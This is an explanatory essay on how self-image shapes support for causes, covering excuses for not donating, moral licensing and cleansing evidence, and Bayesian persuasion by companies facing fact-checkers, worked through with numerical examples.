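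Caring and uncaring women want different things from the search. In the two-type example, with v_H = 1, v_L = 0, c = 0.6, μ = 0.4 and h = 0.5, suppose that a caring woman donates unless she has a reason not to. Declining without an excuse then proves that a woman is uncaring. If both types search equally hard, having an excuse reveals nothing about a woman's type and leaves her self-image at 0.5. Any acceptable excuse is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to an uncaring woman, however strong it is.

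A caring woman wants to avoid wasting her money. If a report lowers her belief to 0.1, she saves a net 0.5 by declining but loses 0.2 in self-image, so finding the report is worth 0.3 to her. A report that lowers her belief only to 0.3 is worth 0.1. So she gains more than the uncaring woman from a damning report but less from a mildly discouraging one.

In general, when donating is the default, the caring type searches harder if acceptable excuses leave an average belief below

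[c − μ(v_H − v_L)]/v_H

which is 0.2 here. A larger weight on self-image lowers this figure and makes it more likely that the uncaring type searches harder.

What an excuse reveals depends on how hard each type searches. If x_H and x_L are the two types' chances of finding a report, then

E[v | excuse] = [h·x_H·v_H + (1−h)·x_L·v_L] / [h·x_H + (1−h)·x_L]

If caring women are twice as likely to find an excuse, having one raises a woman's self-image from one half to two thirds. If uncaring women are twice as likely to find one, it lowers her self-image to one third, which is still better than having no excuse. The strength of the excuse doesn't matter as long as it is acceptable, because caring and uncaring women use the same excuses.

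### Strict and lenient standards

An excuse is acceptable if a caring woman who found it would also decline. The highest belief at which she would do so is the standard for excuses:

b̂ = [c − μ(v_H − E[v | excuse])]/v_H

The standard for excuses is the donation threshold from the previous section, which was 0.4, with v-bar replaced by the inference from having an excuse. If caring women are twice as likely to find excuses, the standard is 0.47, which is lenient because weaker excuses are enough. If uncaring women are twice as likely to find them, the standard is 0.33, which is strict.

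Rumours of fraud can therefore make weak excuses acceptable. If a few companies are known to have made up their clean-ups, a caring woman has good reason to investigate, and she won't think badly of herself for looking. If she then finds only vague accounting, she can decline on that basis. Bénabou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prejudice. If people think there is even a small chance that a group is treacherous, investigating it seems justified, and minor anecdotes then become acceptable reasons for treating the group badly.

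The result is different if a caring woman would decline when she has no evidence. She then also searches for reasons to donate, which an uncaring woman never does. She always searches harder than an uncaring woman, so having an excuse suggests that a woman cares, and the standard is lenient. Declining without an excuse is only moderately shameful, because a caring woman might have searched and found nothing.

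Either default can be possible at the same starting belief. Suppose the woman starts at 0.3, and finding a report with probability x costs 0.15x². Six reports in seven would lower her belief to 0.25, and the seventh would raise it to 0.6. If caring people donate by default, uncaring women search harder, and a standard of 0.36 is possible. If caring people decline by default, caring women search harder, and the standard is about 0.45. An unusual report that left her belief at 0.4 would therefore excuse her from donating only if declining is the default.

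Bénabou and colleagues state that strict and lenient standards coexist over a range of starting beliefs, but their proof establishes only that the two defaults coexist. The range in the proof begins at the lowest belief at which donating can be the default, which is 0.2 in this example. Under their condition, a standard can be strict only if the average belief after an acceptable excuse is above 0.2, and this average must be below the starting belief. The standard will therefore normally be lenient under both defaults near the bottom of the range. The example avoids this problem because its starting belief is higher and none of its reports is damning.

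The example also shows how a weak report can have a large effect. When donating is the default and the woman has no report, her self-image payoff is 0.4 and her threshold is 0.2, as in the previous section, so she donates at her starting belief of 0.3. The discouraging report lowers her belief only to 0.25, which is still above 0.2. But the report also gives her an excuse, and declining with an excuse implies a type of 0.41 instead of 0. This reduces her self-image payoff to 0.24 and raises her threshold to 0.36, so she declines, mainly because the report changes what declining would reveal about her.

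### Excuses and real doubts

Someone who cites doubt about a claim when declining to support a cause may be responding to the doubt or using it as an excuse. To tell which, an experimenter has to see how the same person treats the same doubt when she has nothing to gain from it.

In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), Exley tested whether people use risk as an excuse not to give. She first measured how much money for a charity each participant valued as highly as a given sum for themselves. Participants then compared lotteries with certain sums, each paying either them or the charity. When the lottery and the certain sum had the same recipient, participants treated risk to the charity's payment much as they treated risk to their own. When they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they became more averse to risk in the charity's payment and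 less averse to risk in their own. A real dislike of risk doesn't explain this difference, because it would have affected both sets of choices.

Exley's later paper, *Using Charity Performance Metrics as an Excuse Not to Give* (2020), applies the same idea to figures on how well charities perform. People can treat a mediocre figure as a reason to keep their money, even if it would matter less to them when choosing between charities. In the river example, a checker who publishes a detailed score could therefore give people more excuses than one who only confirms or disputes the claim.

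People may also stop looking for evidence once what they have found suits them. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Carl Heese and Si Chen (2025) in which subjects could gather information on whether a profitable choice harmed someone else. Subjects stopped earlier when the information so far suggested that the choice did no harm. They would therefore tend to end up with the belief that suited them, even if each piece of information was accurate.

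In the experiment by Adrian Hillenbrand and Eugenio Verrina (2022) mentioned earlier, people received arguments without having to search for them. According to Bénabou and colleagues' summary, the arguments for giving worked especially well on selfish people and made those who gave nothing look worse, while the arguments against giving protected the image of people who gave nothing. Both effects on image fit the model. But the arguments against giving didn't reduce total giving, so people don't always use an excuse when they have one.

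### What offering evidence does to support

A report that nobody can avoid raises support when a claim is true and lowers it when the claim is false, so its effect on total support depends on what people believed before. The table uses the numbers from the model of wilful ignorance, with uniform types, a donation costing 0.6 and a report that is always right.

| Belief before the report | Donate without a report | Donate if the report confirms the claim | Average with the report |
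|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.67 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 60% | 48% |

The report raises average support when people start with a belief below two thirds and lowers it when they start above. Nobody donates if the report finds the claim false. A company that is telling the truth gains in every row, and most from sceptical people. These figures assume that everyone believes the report and that reading it isn't itself a sign of caring.

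If the report is optional, the people who don't read it are likely to be those who suspect that the claim is true and don't want to donate. They are also the people whose behaviour might have changed if the report had confirmed the claim. In the example with a belief of 0.8, the women with types between 0.33 and 0.35 would have donated if they had read it. Vu, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), concludes that some altruism is reluctant, since people who feel obliged to help when they know the facts may prefer not to learn them.

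Showing people the answer should therefore work better than offering a link to it, as the experiments with defaults suggest. But people may then avoid the request itself. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues found that many people chose to be out when they knew that a fundraiser was coming to the door. In an online field experiment by Maja Adena and Steffen Huck, opera-goers booking tickets gave more when they had to tick a box to decline to donate than when they could carry on without answering. The opera house could see who donated in both versions, so the difference probably came from what customers had to admit to themselves.

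## How one act of support changes the next threshold

A person who has just supported a cause, or refused to, starts from a different self-image the next time somebody asks her for help. In the two-type donation example, where v_H = 1, v_L = 0, c = 0.6 and μ = 0.4, a donation proves that a woman cares and so raises her self-image from h to 1. A caring woman's threshold is therefore

b* = 0.6 − 0.4(1 − h)

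| Self-image before the choice, h | Self-image payoff | Threshold for donating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

If a woman is certain that she cares, she can't learn anything about herself from donating, so self-image no longer affects her threshold. If she has instead come to doubt that she cares, she has more to gain from donating and does so on much weaker evidence.

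Psychologists call it moral licensing when a good act makes people behave less well afterwards, and moral cleansing, or compensation, when a bad act makes them behave better. Bénabou and Henkel explain both by self-image. Someone who has behaved well thinks well enough of herself to accept some harm to her self-image, while someone who has behaved badly tries to repair hers.

A donation is too revealing to illustrate cleansing, because the only women who decline when the evidence is good are uncaring, and they never donate. So suppose the company first asks for the anonymous signature and a month later asks for a donation. As in the earlier illustration, signing raises a woman's self-image from one half to two thirds, and refusing lowers it to one quarter. Her threshold for donating is then 0.47 if she signed, 0.30 if she refused, and 0.40 if she never saw the form. A caring woman with a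 belief of one third therefore donates only if she refused to sign.

These shifts are easy to misread in data. At a belief of 0.5, every caring woman donates whether she signed or not, so two thirds of the signers donate but only a quarter of the refusers do. This looks like consistency, even though signing raised the signers' thresholds. An experimenter could avoid this problem by showing the form to a random half of the women. But one caring woman in five would refuse to sign, and her threshold would fall, so the average threshold among caring women would rise only from 0.40 to 0.43, half the rise for a woman who signs.

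The formula assumes that she expects caring people to decline when the evidence is weak. If she expects them to donate even then, her threshold is 0.2 at any self-image short of certainty, so she should show neither licensing nor cleansing.

### When a better self-image leads to more support

With these numbers, a better self-image can only raise the threshold. In Bénabou and Tirole's 2011 model of identity, on which Bénabou and Henkel build, it can also lower the threshold. People who don't care much about a cause may also support it to protect their self-image, and they have more to protect when that self-image is good.

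The donation example gives the same result if the weight on self-image is 0.8. Uncaring women then imitate caring ones, but only as long as donating leaves a woman's self-image at 0.75 or more. When fewer women care, a smaller share of uncaring women can imitate them. The table shows the results for a belief of 0.5.

| Self-image before the choice, h | Uncaring women who donate | Caring women who donate |
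|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

Donations collapse once h reaches 0.875. A caring woman loses 0.1 by donating, because the cost of 0.6 exceeds the expected benefit of 0.5. Proof that she cares is then worth at most 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, so it can't outweigh the loss. If caring women stop donating, declining is no longer shameful, and uncaring women stop too.

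An uncaring woman whose self-image improves from 0.2 to 0.5 is therefore four times as likely to donate, which an observer would call consistency. If it improves from 0.8 to 0.9, she stops donating, which is licensing. A threat to self-image can also either increase or reduce donations. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 makes everyone donate, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 makes most of the uncaring women who were donating stop.

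This result requires that people care enough about their self-image to make imitation worthwhile, and that they discount correctly for the imitators. It also assumes that people with a secure self-image settle on the equilibrium that suits both types. The collapse is sudden because the model has only two types, and with many degrees of caring the decline should be more gradual. The model can be made to fit almost any single experiment after the fact. To test it, a researcher would have to measure how people saw themselves beforehand and predict the direction of the change.

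### Escalating commitment

Supporting a cause can also give a person more reason to want to believe she cares about it. Bénabou and Henkel describe a stock of assets, A, which grows by r each time a person acts. For the woman who joined a river trust, these assets include her friendships there and her knowledge of rivers. The enjoyment she anticipates is A multiplied by her belief about how much she cares.

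Suppose that each donation comes with a day out with the trust. If donating proves that she cares, she ends up with A + r assets that she values fully. If she declines, she has A assets that she values at h. Her payoff from donating, apart from the good it does and what it costs, is therefore

s = μ[A(1 − h) + r]

The first term is the self-image payoff from before, multiplied by what she has already put in. The second is the value of adding to the stock.

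Let μ be 0.4, A be 1, r be 0.25 and h be 0.5. Then s is 0.3 and a caring woman's threshold is 0.3. The following year her stock is 1.25. If she still takes last year's donation as proof that she cares, h is 1, s falls to 0.1 and her threshold rises to 0.5, so she is harder to persuade. But if her doubts have returned to even odds, s is 0.35 and her threshold falls to 0.25. Her larger stock makes her easier to persuade than in the first year only if her self-image, h, has fallen back below 0.6.

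With a larger stock, her doubts persist even if her memory is perfect. Suppose A is 3. Declining would now mark her as uncaring and make everything she has built up seem worthless. Donating keeps her self-image at one half and is worth 0.4 × 3.25 × 0.5 = 0.65. This exceeds the cost of 0.6 even for a woman who doesn't care about the river. Since both types donate, she learns nothing about herself. She begins the next year with the same doubts and a stock of 3.25, so she has more reason to donate again.

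Bénabou and Henkel call such cases identity traps. In this one, an uncaring woman has a payoff of 0.05 after the cost of her donation. She would have 0.6 if neither type donated, but that wouldn't last because a caring woman could gain by donating to prove that she cares. Bénabou and Henkel's examples of escalation include workaholism, compulsive religious ritual and political activism. They add that escalation can be good for someone with weak willpower.

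She makes no friends and learns nothing about rivers by signing anonymously, so r is zero and this mechanism shouldn't operate. It applies to causes that people join, and mostly to people who have already contributed a lot to them.

### How strong the evidence for licensing is

A 2001 experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller made licensing well known. Participants who had a chance to reject blatantly prejudiced statements later gave more discriminatory answers in a hypothetical hiring task. The difference was 0.87 standard deviations in the original study, but only 0.15 in a multi-site replication with 3,286 participants.

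Other findings have held up less well in later studies. Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked people to write about their own moral traits and found that they then gave less to charity. Karl Aquino and colleagues used the same task and found more prosocial behaviour, while Irene Blanken and colleagues found no effect. Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay tried to replicate a study in which remembering a recent good deed had reduced donations, but found that remembering one increased them.

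The meta-analysis *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann et al., 2024) combined 217 effects from experiments in which people first did, recalled or imagined something good. The average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations in the direction of licensing, where doing good once makes people less likely to do it again. But the average included foot-in-the-door studies, in which someone asks for a small favour before a large one, and these showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. A second meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung et al., 2025), compared 115 licensing experiments by whether anybody was watching.

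In the table, positive numbers mean licensing and negative numbers mean consistency. The last column allows for unpublished studies with weaker results.

| Experiments | Average effect | Corrected for missing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Later act is harmful, such as cheating (Ferguson and colleagues) | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Small favour, then a larger one (Ferguson and colleagues) | −0.44 | No sign of bias |
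| Participants knew someone would see their responses (Rotella and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Others present but not watching directly (Rotella and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Nobody watching (Rotella and colleagues) | 0.13 | −0.01 |

In experiments where participants were unobserved, which are the most relevant to self-image, the licensing effect disappears after correction. Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation with other people, which would also explain why it has been hard to reproduce online. But their estimate for observed behaviour is based on only 11 effects from 546 people, and after correction its plausible range is 0 to 0.79. They call the evidence on self-image inconclusive.

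The null result for private behaviour counts less against self-signalling because participants could often have learned little about themselves from the first act, having only imagined a good deed or written about one. Experimenters also favour first tasks that nearly everyone agrees to do. If 98 per cent of caring people and 94 per cent of uncaring people comply, complying raises a person's self-image only from 0.5 to 0.51. The threshold in the donation example then rises from 0.400 to 0.404, which is too small a change for an experiment of ordinary size to detect.

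The same reasoning makes some of the positive results harder to explain by self-signalling. Bénabou and Henkel describe a field experiment by John List and Fatemeh Momeni in which a firm told workers it was giving 5 per cent of its wage bill to charity on their behalf. Shirking and cheating increased, even though the workers hadn't chosen to give anything and so had no new evidence of their generosity. They may have taken credit for the gift anyway, or they may have resented it.

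In a 2025 laboratory study in China by Hong, Tirole and Zhang, people gave more in public when the audience was larger, and afterwards gave less in private. This fits a self-image explanation better if people take their own generosity at face value, because a clear-sighted person should give herself less credit for a gift made in front of a large audience. Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues had people play sixteen dictator games in a row, and found that those who gave more in one game gave less in the next. That fits licensing and cleansing, but people could also have had a total in mind and spread it unevenly across the games.

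### Evidence for cleansing

In a second meta-analysis, of 132 effects from 14,443 participants, Ferguson and colleagues looked at experiments in which people first did, recalled or imagined something bad. These people were more likely than a control group to do good afterwards, by 0.27 standard deviations. In an experiment by Matteo Ploner and Tobias Regner, for example, participants rolled a die to determine how much money they had to share. Those who cheated in private were later more generous with the money.

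This is what the threshold formula predicts when someone's self-image is threatened, though guilt towards a victim or a wish to return unearned money could have the same effect. Ferguson and colleagues found no conditions under which one bad act reliably led to another. This is weak evidence against the part of the 2011 model in which people with a poor self-image give up, since most people probably think fairly well of themselves even after recalling a single bad deed in a laboratory.

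### Why small favours lead to larger ones

Foot-in-the-door studies had the largest effect in Ferguson and colleagues' analysis, at −0.44. In one of these studies, by Robert Foss and Carolyn Dempsey, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The studies are small, averaging about 90 participants, and none of the unpublished results that Ferguson and colleagues obtained came from foot-in-the-door experiments. Still, when they tested whether missing studies had inflated the effect, they found no sign of it.

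The basic threshold formula instead predicts that the woman will be harder to persuade the second time if the first favour improved her self-image. The usual explanation for why she is easier to persuade comes from Bem's self-perception theory, in which she concludes that she is the kind of person who helps and then acts accordingly. This lowers her threshold only if she wants to live up to her self-image, as in the middle range of the 2011 model, or if she gained something from the first act that is worth building on.

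Another possibility is that the first act changes what she believes about the company. Yang, in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, models a person who makes a choice, then adjusts her beliefs to feel better about it, and then chooses again. She pays a psychological cost for moving her beliefs away from where the evidence left them. If θ measures how much she wants to feel better about the first choice, and we ignore the effect of her next choice, the best adjustment multiplies the odds of each possibility by

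e^(θ × difference in payoff)

The woman is better off by 1 if she signs a true claim than if she signs a false one. With θ = 0.7, her odds roughly double after she signs, and her belief that the company is telling the truth rises from one third to one half. If signing also raises her self-image to two thirds, her threshold for donating rises from 0.40 to 0.47. She now donates, though she wouldn't have if she had never seen the form. Someone who saw only her choices would wrongly conclude that signing had lowered her threshold.

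Yang's account also applies when people learn nothing about themselves from the first act. A worker takes a job in a chemical plant during a slump, although he thinks the chemical is as likely to be poisonous as safe. Almost anyone would have taken the job, so he learns nothing about himself. But he dislikes the thought that he is being poisoned, so he persuades himself that the chemical is probably safe and stays on after better options appear. Yang argues that this fits experiments in which most people comply with a request and then change their opinions to match, whereas a person who followed Bayes' rule would learn very little about herself from complying.

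### Which acts lead to more support and which to less

Whether other people see the first act seems to matter, but the findings conflict. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza (2014) studied token support, such as signing a petition, followed by a request for more substantial help, such as volunteering. According to Ferguson and colleagues, Kristofferson's team found licensing only when both acts were public, and consistency when the token act was private. This agrees with Rotella and colleagues' result for observed behaviour. A private token is plausibly better evidence of caring, since people don't give it to impress others. But in the basic formula, better evidence of caring should raise the next threshold by more, so the formula doesn't explain why private support led to more help.

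Other researchers have found different patterns. Monin and Miller found licensing whether the two acts had the same audience or different ones, while Greene and Low (2014) found it only when the second act was private. Ferguson and colleagues compared experiments that had one audience with those that had two and found no reliable difference.

The cost of the first act poses a similar problem. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) lists an experiment by Ayelet Gneezy and colleagues (2012) in which costless good deeds led to licensing and costly ones to consistency. Self-perception theory predicts that a costly act leads to consistency, because it is stronger evidence of character. The threshold formula predicts that a costless act, which almost everyone would do, changes nothing and that a costly one makes the person do less afterwards. The formula can match the finding for costly acts only if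 those acts also give people a stake in the cause. It can match the finding for costless acts only if people give themselves too much credit for them.

Across many studies, the effect of cost is uncertain. Ferguson and colleagues had no direct measure of cost, so they compared acts people performed with acts they only imagined. Real acts led to consistency (by 0.16 standard deviations) and imagined acts led to licensing (by 0.17). This difference was no longer reliable once they accounted for the foot-in-the-door studies and for whether the later act was good or bad. Among Rotella and colleagues' licensing experiments, which exclude the foot-in-the-door literature, real acts produced as much licensing as imagined ones.

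Donnelly's list also includes time and frame of mind. Recent good deeds are supposed to license, while distant ones encourage consistency. Similarly, thinking of a deed as progress towards a goal is supposed to license, while thinking of it as a sign of commitment encourages consistency. The contrast between recent and distant deeds resembles the escalation example, in which the woman does little more while her donation still reassures her and gives more readily once her doubts return. But the evidence for that contrast comes from the study of recalled deeds that Rotella and Barclay failed to replicate. Ferguson and colleagues grouped experiments by whether they drew attention to a person's identity or only to what she had done. The averages were −0.06 and 0.04 respectively, and they couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

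The evidence is therefore too weak to justify raising a woman's threshold for the next request after she has signed the anonymous form. If the same company soon asks her for something bigger, she is somewhat more likely to agree, judging by the foot-in-the-door studies, perhaps because she now has more faith in the company. Licensing is more plausible if she signed in front of her friends and they are still watching when the second request comes.

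## When a sender tries to win the support

In the first example, half of the companies that weren't paying for a clean-up announced one anyway, and the woman took that figure as given. But a company that wants signatures can choose how often to make the claim when it is false, a rate we can call r. A higher r gives the company more chances to win support it doesn't deserve, but it also makes each announcement weaker evidence.

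Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. A sender commits to a rule for what to say in each situation, and the audience knows the rule and updates by Bayes' rule. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) gives the example of a used-car dealer. Three cars in ten are good, and the buyer will take a car only if he thinks it is at least as likely to be good as bad. If the dealer graded the cars honestly, he would sell 30 per cent of them. If he instead passes every good car and three in seven of the bad ones, 60 per cent pass, half of those are good, and the buyer takes every car that passes. The buyer knows what the dealer is doing, but he can't gain by ignoring the grades.

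The company can do the same. Let b₀ be the woman's belief before the announcement, and suppose that the company always announces a genuine clean-up. The announcement divides her odds against the claim by 1/r, or equivalently multiplies her odds in favour by 1/r, and she signs if the result is at least 1/K. Without a checker, the highest r that still wins her signature is therefore

r = K × b₀/(1−b₀)

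or 1 if this is more than 1. The evidence equivalent K is thus also the factor by which the self-image payoff multiplies the false claims a company can get away with. If b₀ is 0.4, the company can make two thirds of its possible false claims when s is 0, and 81 per cent of them when s is 0.1.

### Two ways to deal with a checker

Desai and Liu add a checker and divide the game into four stages. The company first commits to r, before it knows whether it will have a genuine record on the next cause. Then an event occurs, such as Earth Day or an oil spill, and the company learns whether its record is genuine and either makes the claim or stays silent. The checker investigates any claim and reports. Finally, the woman decides whether to sign. The company's payoff is 1 if she signs and 0 if she doesn't, whether or not it made the claim.

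If she is in the always-back zone, the company sets r at 1. Otherwise it has two options. Under what Desai and Liu call self-sufficiency, it lies so rarely that she will sign even after a negative report. That report multiplies her odds by (1−p)/(1−q), so the highest r that works is

r = K × (1−p)/(1−q) × b₀/(1−b₀)

Under complementarity, the company gives up on winning her signature after a negative report and relies on the checker to confirm some of its false claims. It then needs only

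r = K × p/q × b₀/(1−b₀)

again with a maximum of 1. The maximum applies once b₀ reaches q(1−s)/[q(1−s) + p(1+s)], the lower cutoff that Desai and Liu's appendix misprints. With p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the misprint would have a company facing a prior of 0.1 make the claim every time it is false. The correct figure is 41 per cent.

The company's profit is the probability that she signs. A self-sufficient company wins her signature whenever it makes the claim, which gives

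b₀[1 + K(1−p)/(1−q)]

A company that relies on the checker earns b₀p + (1−b₀)qr, which is b₀p(1+K) while r is below 1. Comparing the two profits while r is below 1, b₀ cancels, and self-sufficiency is at least as good if

p ≤ [2 − (1−s)q]/(3 − 2q + s)

Below this accuracy, self-sufficiency is the better choice at any prior outside the always-back zone. Above it, the company relies on the checker as long as the woman's prior is below

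q(1−q)(1−s)/[q(p−q)(1−s) + 2(1−p)]

and returns to self-sufficiency above that. With a sceptical audience, a self-sufficient company could hardly ever lie, so it has more to gain from occasional mistaken confirmations.

Desai and Liu call the woman "internally focused" when p is below the switching accuracy and "externally focused" when it is above. Under their formula, a stronger self-image motive can move her from internally to externally focused, because the switching accuracy falls as s rises. This is the opposite of what the names suggest. When p is 0.65 and q is 0.3, for example, she counts as internally focused if s is 0.1 and externally focused if s is 0.5.

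### What a better checker changes

The table uses a prior of 0.4 and a checker that wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false claims. All columns after r show probabilities before anyone knows whether the company's record is genuine.

| s | Checker's p | r | False claim made | False claim backed | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No checker | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
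| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | No checker | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

When s is 0.1, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increases how often the company makes a false claim from 28 to 60 per cent of the time. But the woman now signs only after a confirmation, so the probability that she backs a false claim falls from 0.28 to 0.18. The number of false claims is therefore a misleading measure of whether the checker works.

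At p = 0.6 the report never changes what she does, since she signs every claim the company makes. The checker still protects her, because the company has to be honest enough that she will sign even after a negative report. This cuts the false claims she backs from 0.49 to 0.28.

The row for p = 0.8 shows that a better checker can hurt the woman when the company adjusts its claims, which couldn't happen if the claims were fixed. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the company becomes steadily more honest, but at about 0.84 it switches to relying on the checker and starts to lie whenever it can. At p = 0.9, to be believed despite a negative report, it could lie only 12 per cent of the time, which would add just 7 percentage points to its profit from true claims. By lying every time, it gains 18 points from mistaken confirmations and loses 4 from true claims that the checker fails to confirm. Going from 0.8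 to 0.9 raises the woman's chance of a mistake from 14 to 22 per cent, counting the true claims she now ignores.

When s is 0.5, the results are reversed. A checker with p = 0.6 has no effect because the woman is in the always-back zone. A checker with p = 0.9 moves her out of that zone, so the company cuts r from 1 to 0.29.

The last row also contradicts the remark in Desai and Liu's conclusion that the company makes its claim more often as the self-image payoff rises. That is true as long as the company keeps the same strategy. But with p at 0.9, raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the company from complementarity to self-sufficiency, and it makes the claim 57 per cent of the time instead of always. Its profit does rise, as they say, though only from 0.54 to 0.57.

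Some people see the announcement but never the checker's report. Desai and Liu treat them in an appendix, and in this example a few of them make a large difference. At p = 0.9 and s = 0.1, a company that always makes the claim leaves their belief at 0.4, short of the 0.45 they need. If there are more than about 4 of them for every 100 people who do see the report, the company does better by cutting r to 0.81 and winning them all. (Desai and Liu's condition would put the figure at 33, but it ignores the fact that r can't exceed 1.)

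### Whether senders really lie more

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) studies a checker that never disputes a true claim and exposes a false one with some probability. In the notation used here, p is 1 and only q varies. A negative report therefore proves a lie, so self-sufficiency would require complete honesty, and the company relies on escaping detection.

The company can exactly cancel the checker's effect by lying more often. Suppose the prior is 0.2 and s is 0.1. Without a checker, the company makes 31 per cent of its possible false claims. If the checker exposes half of them, a claim that escapes is more believable, so the company can double r to 61 per cent, and the woman backs just as many false claims as before. Better detection helps her only once the checker exposes more than about 69 per cent of false claims, because r has then reached 1 and the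 company cannot lie any more often.

Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, find that lying first rises and then falls as detection improves. A claim that passes the detector gains credibility, which encourages lying at first, but once the detector catches many lies, the risk of an alarm discourages it. Their best detector catches only an intermediate share of lies, because a more sensitive one would raise too many false alarms. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the checker makes and on what the sender can commit to, so a result from one of these models may not hold in the others.

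In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler tested the prediction on 240 students. An urn held one red ball and two blue ones. The sender chose in advance how often to report each colour truthfully and earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, while the receiver earned $2 for a correct guess. A device flagged false messages with a probability of 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent. In theory, senders should call half of the blue balls red when there is no device, two thirds when it catches a quarter of lies, and all when it catches half.

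The senders didn't lie meaningfully more or less as the device improved, so the device helped the receivers after all. The receivers behaved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, becoming more likely to guess red as the evidence for red grew stronger. Samad and Rentschler suggest that senders dislike lying, aren't sophisticated enough to exploit the device, or don't expect receivers to update correctly. In another experiment, which Rentschler and Samad first described in *Reducing Misinformation* (2023), senders chose how accurate their messages would be. Competition from a second sender made them choose a much higher accuracy, while fact-checking made no difference.

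These results are evidence against assuming that companies will fully offset a better checker. They are weaker evidence about companies with communications departments, whose staff have more practice than a student playing 20 rounds and may feel less guilt. Neither experiment gave receivers a cause to feel good about, so neither tested how self-image changes the sender's choice.

### Supporters who cling to their first opinion

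In Desai and Liu's extension on confirmation bias, a woman gives too much weight to what she already believed about the company. A number k between 0 and 1 measures the bias. Wherever Bayes' rule uses the probability x of some piece of evidence, she uses k + (1−k)x, which pulls every likelihood ratio towards 1. She follows Bayes' rule when k is 0 and ignores all new evidence when k is 1. One passage in the appendix describes k = 1 as fully Bayesian, but the formulas there follow the main text's definition.

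Suppose k is 0.5 and p is 0.9. A confirmation multiplies her odds by only 1.46 instead of 3, and a negative report multiplies them by 0.65 instead of 0.14. The announcement is also weaker and could at most double her odds, even if the company never lied.

Whether this helps the company depends on where she starts. With p at 0.6 and s at 0.1, the bias affects three kinds of supporter differently:

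- At a prior of 0.55, r rises from 0.85 to 1, because negative reports no longer put her off. The always-back zone now starts at 0.50 instead of 0.59.
- At a prior of 0.4, r falls from 0.47 to 0.34, because the company has to be more honest to raise her belief by the same amount.
- Below a prior of 0.25, nothing persuades her. Without the bias, a company could win over any supporter by lying rarely enough.

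If the company is self-sufficient and the bias is slight, the effect changes sign at a prior of about 0.41. If the company relies on the checker, the bias can only reduce r, because a confirmation is worth less to it. At a prior of 0.15, with p at 0.9, even a bias of 0.1 reduces r from 0.65 to 0.48.

The formula discounts favourable and unfavourable evidence in the same way, so "stubbornness" is a more accurate name than "confirmation bias". Someone with confirmation bias in the usual sense would accept a report that supported her view and look for faults in one that didn't. Desai and Liu acknowledge that anchoring on a first impression would produce the same formula.

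### Supporters who believe what suits them

Another kind of supporter distorts her beliefs towards outcomes she would like. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, suppose she does this because she enjoys looking forward to a good result. As in the model of cognitive dissonance in the previous section, her best distortion multiplies the odds by e^(λ × difference in payoff), where λ measures how readily she distorts her beliefs. Here, though, the distortion also affects her choice, so she chooses like a Bayesian whose payoffs are e^(λu) instead of u.

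With equal losses and no self-image payoff, wishful thinking doesn't change whether she signs the free form. She persuades herself that the claim is true if she signs and false if she refuses, and the two temptations are equally strong, so her threshold stays at one half. When s is 0.4, the best outcome of signing is better than the best outcome of refusing, so wishful thinking lowers her threshold further, from 0.30 to 0.29 when λ is 1 and to 0.25 when λ is 2.

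The belief she would report to an interviewer changes much more. When the evidence after the company's announcement supports a belief of one third, a woman with λ at 1 signs and puts the probability that the claim is true at 0.58. With self-signalling alone, her belief would stay at one third.

Augias and Barreto find that whether wishful thinking favours an option depends on how good its best outcome is and how much its outcome varies with the truth. If one option is ahead on both, wishful thinkers choose it on weaker evidence than a Bayesian would need. If each option is ahead on one, wishful thinking favours the more variable option when λ is small and the one with the better best outcome when λ is large.

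Donating has both a higher best possible payoff and a wider range of payoffs than keeping the money. Suppose a donation costs 0.6 and a real clean-up is worth 1 to the donor, while keeping the money has the same payoff whether or not the clean-up is real. Even without a self-image payoff, a λ of 1 lowers her threshold from 0.60 to 0.48. At a prior of 0.4 and without a checker, the company can then raise r from 0.44 to 0.73. It doesn't need to know whether wishful thinking or self-image has made her easier to persuade.

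Wishful thinking can lower the threshold of someone who fears being fooled. If backing a sham is twice as bad for her as ignoring a real clean-up, her threshold for the free signature is 0.67 without wishful thinking and 0.58 with a λ of 1. Once she has signed, she would find it very unpleasant to think she had backed a sham, so she has a strong motive to trust the company. Because she would come to trust it more after signing, she is more willing to sign.

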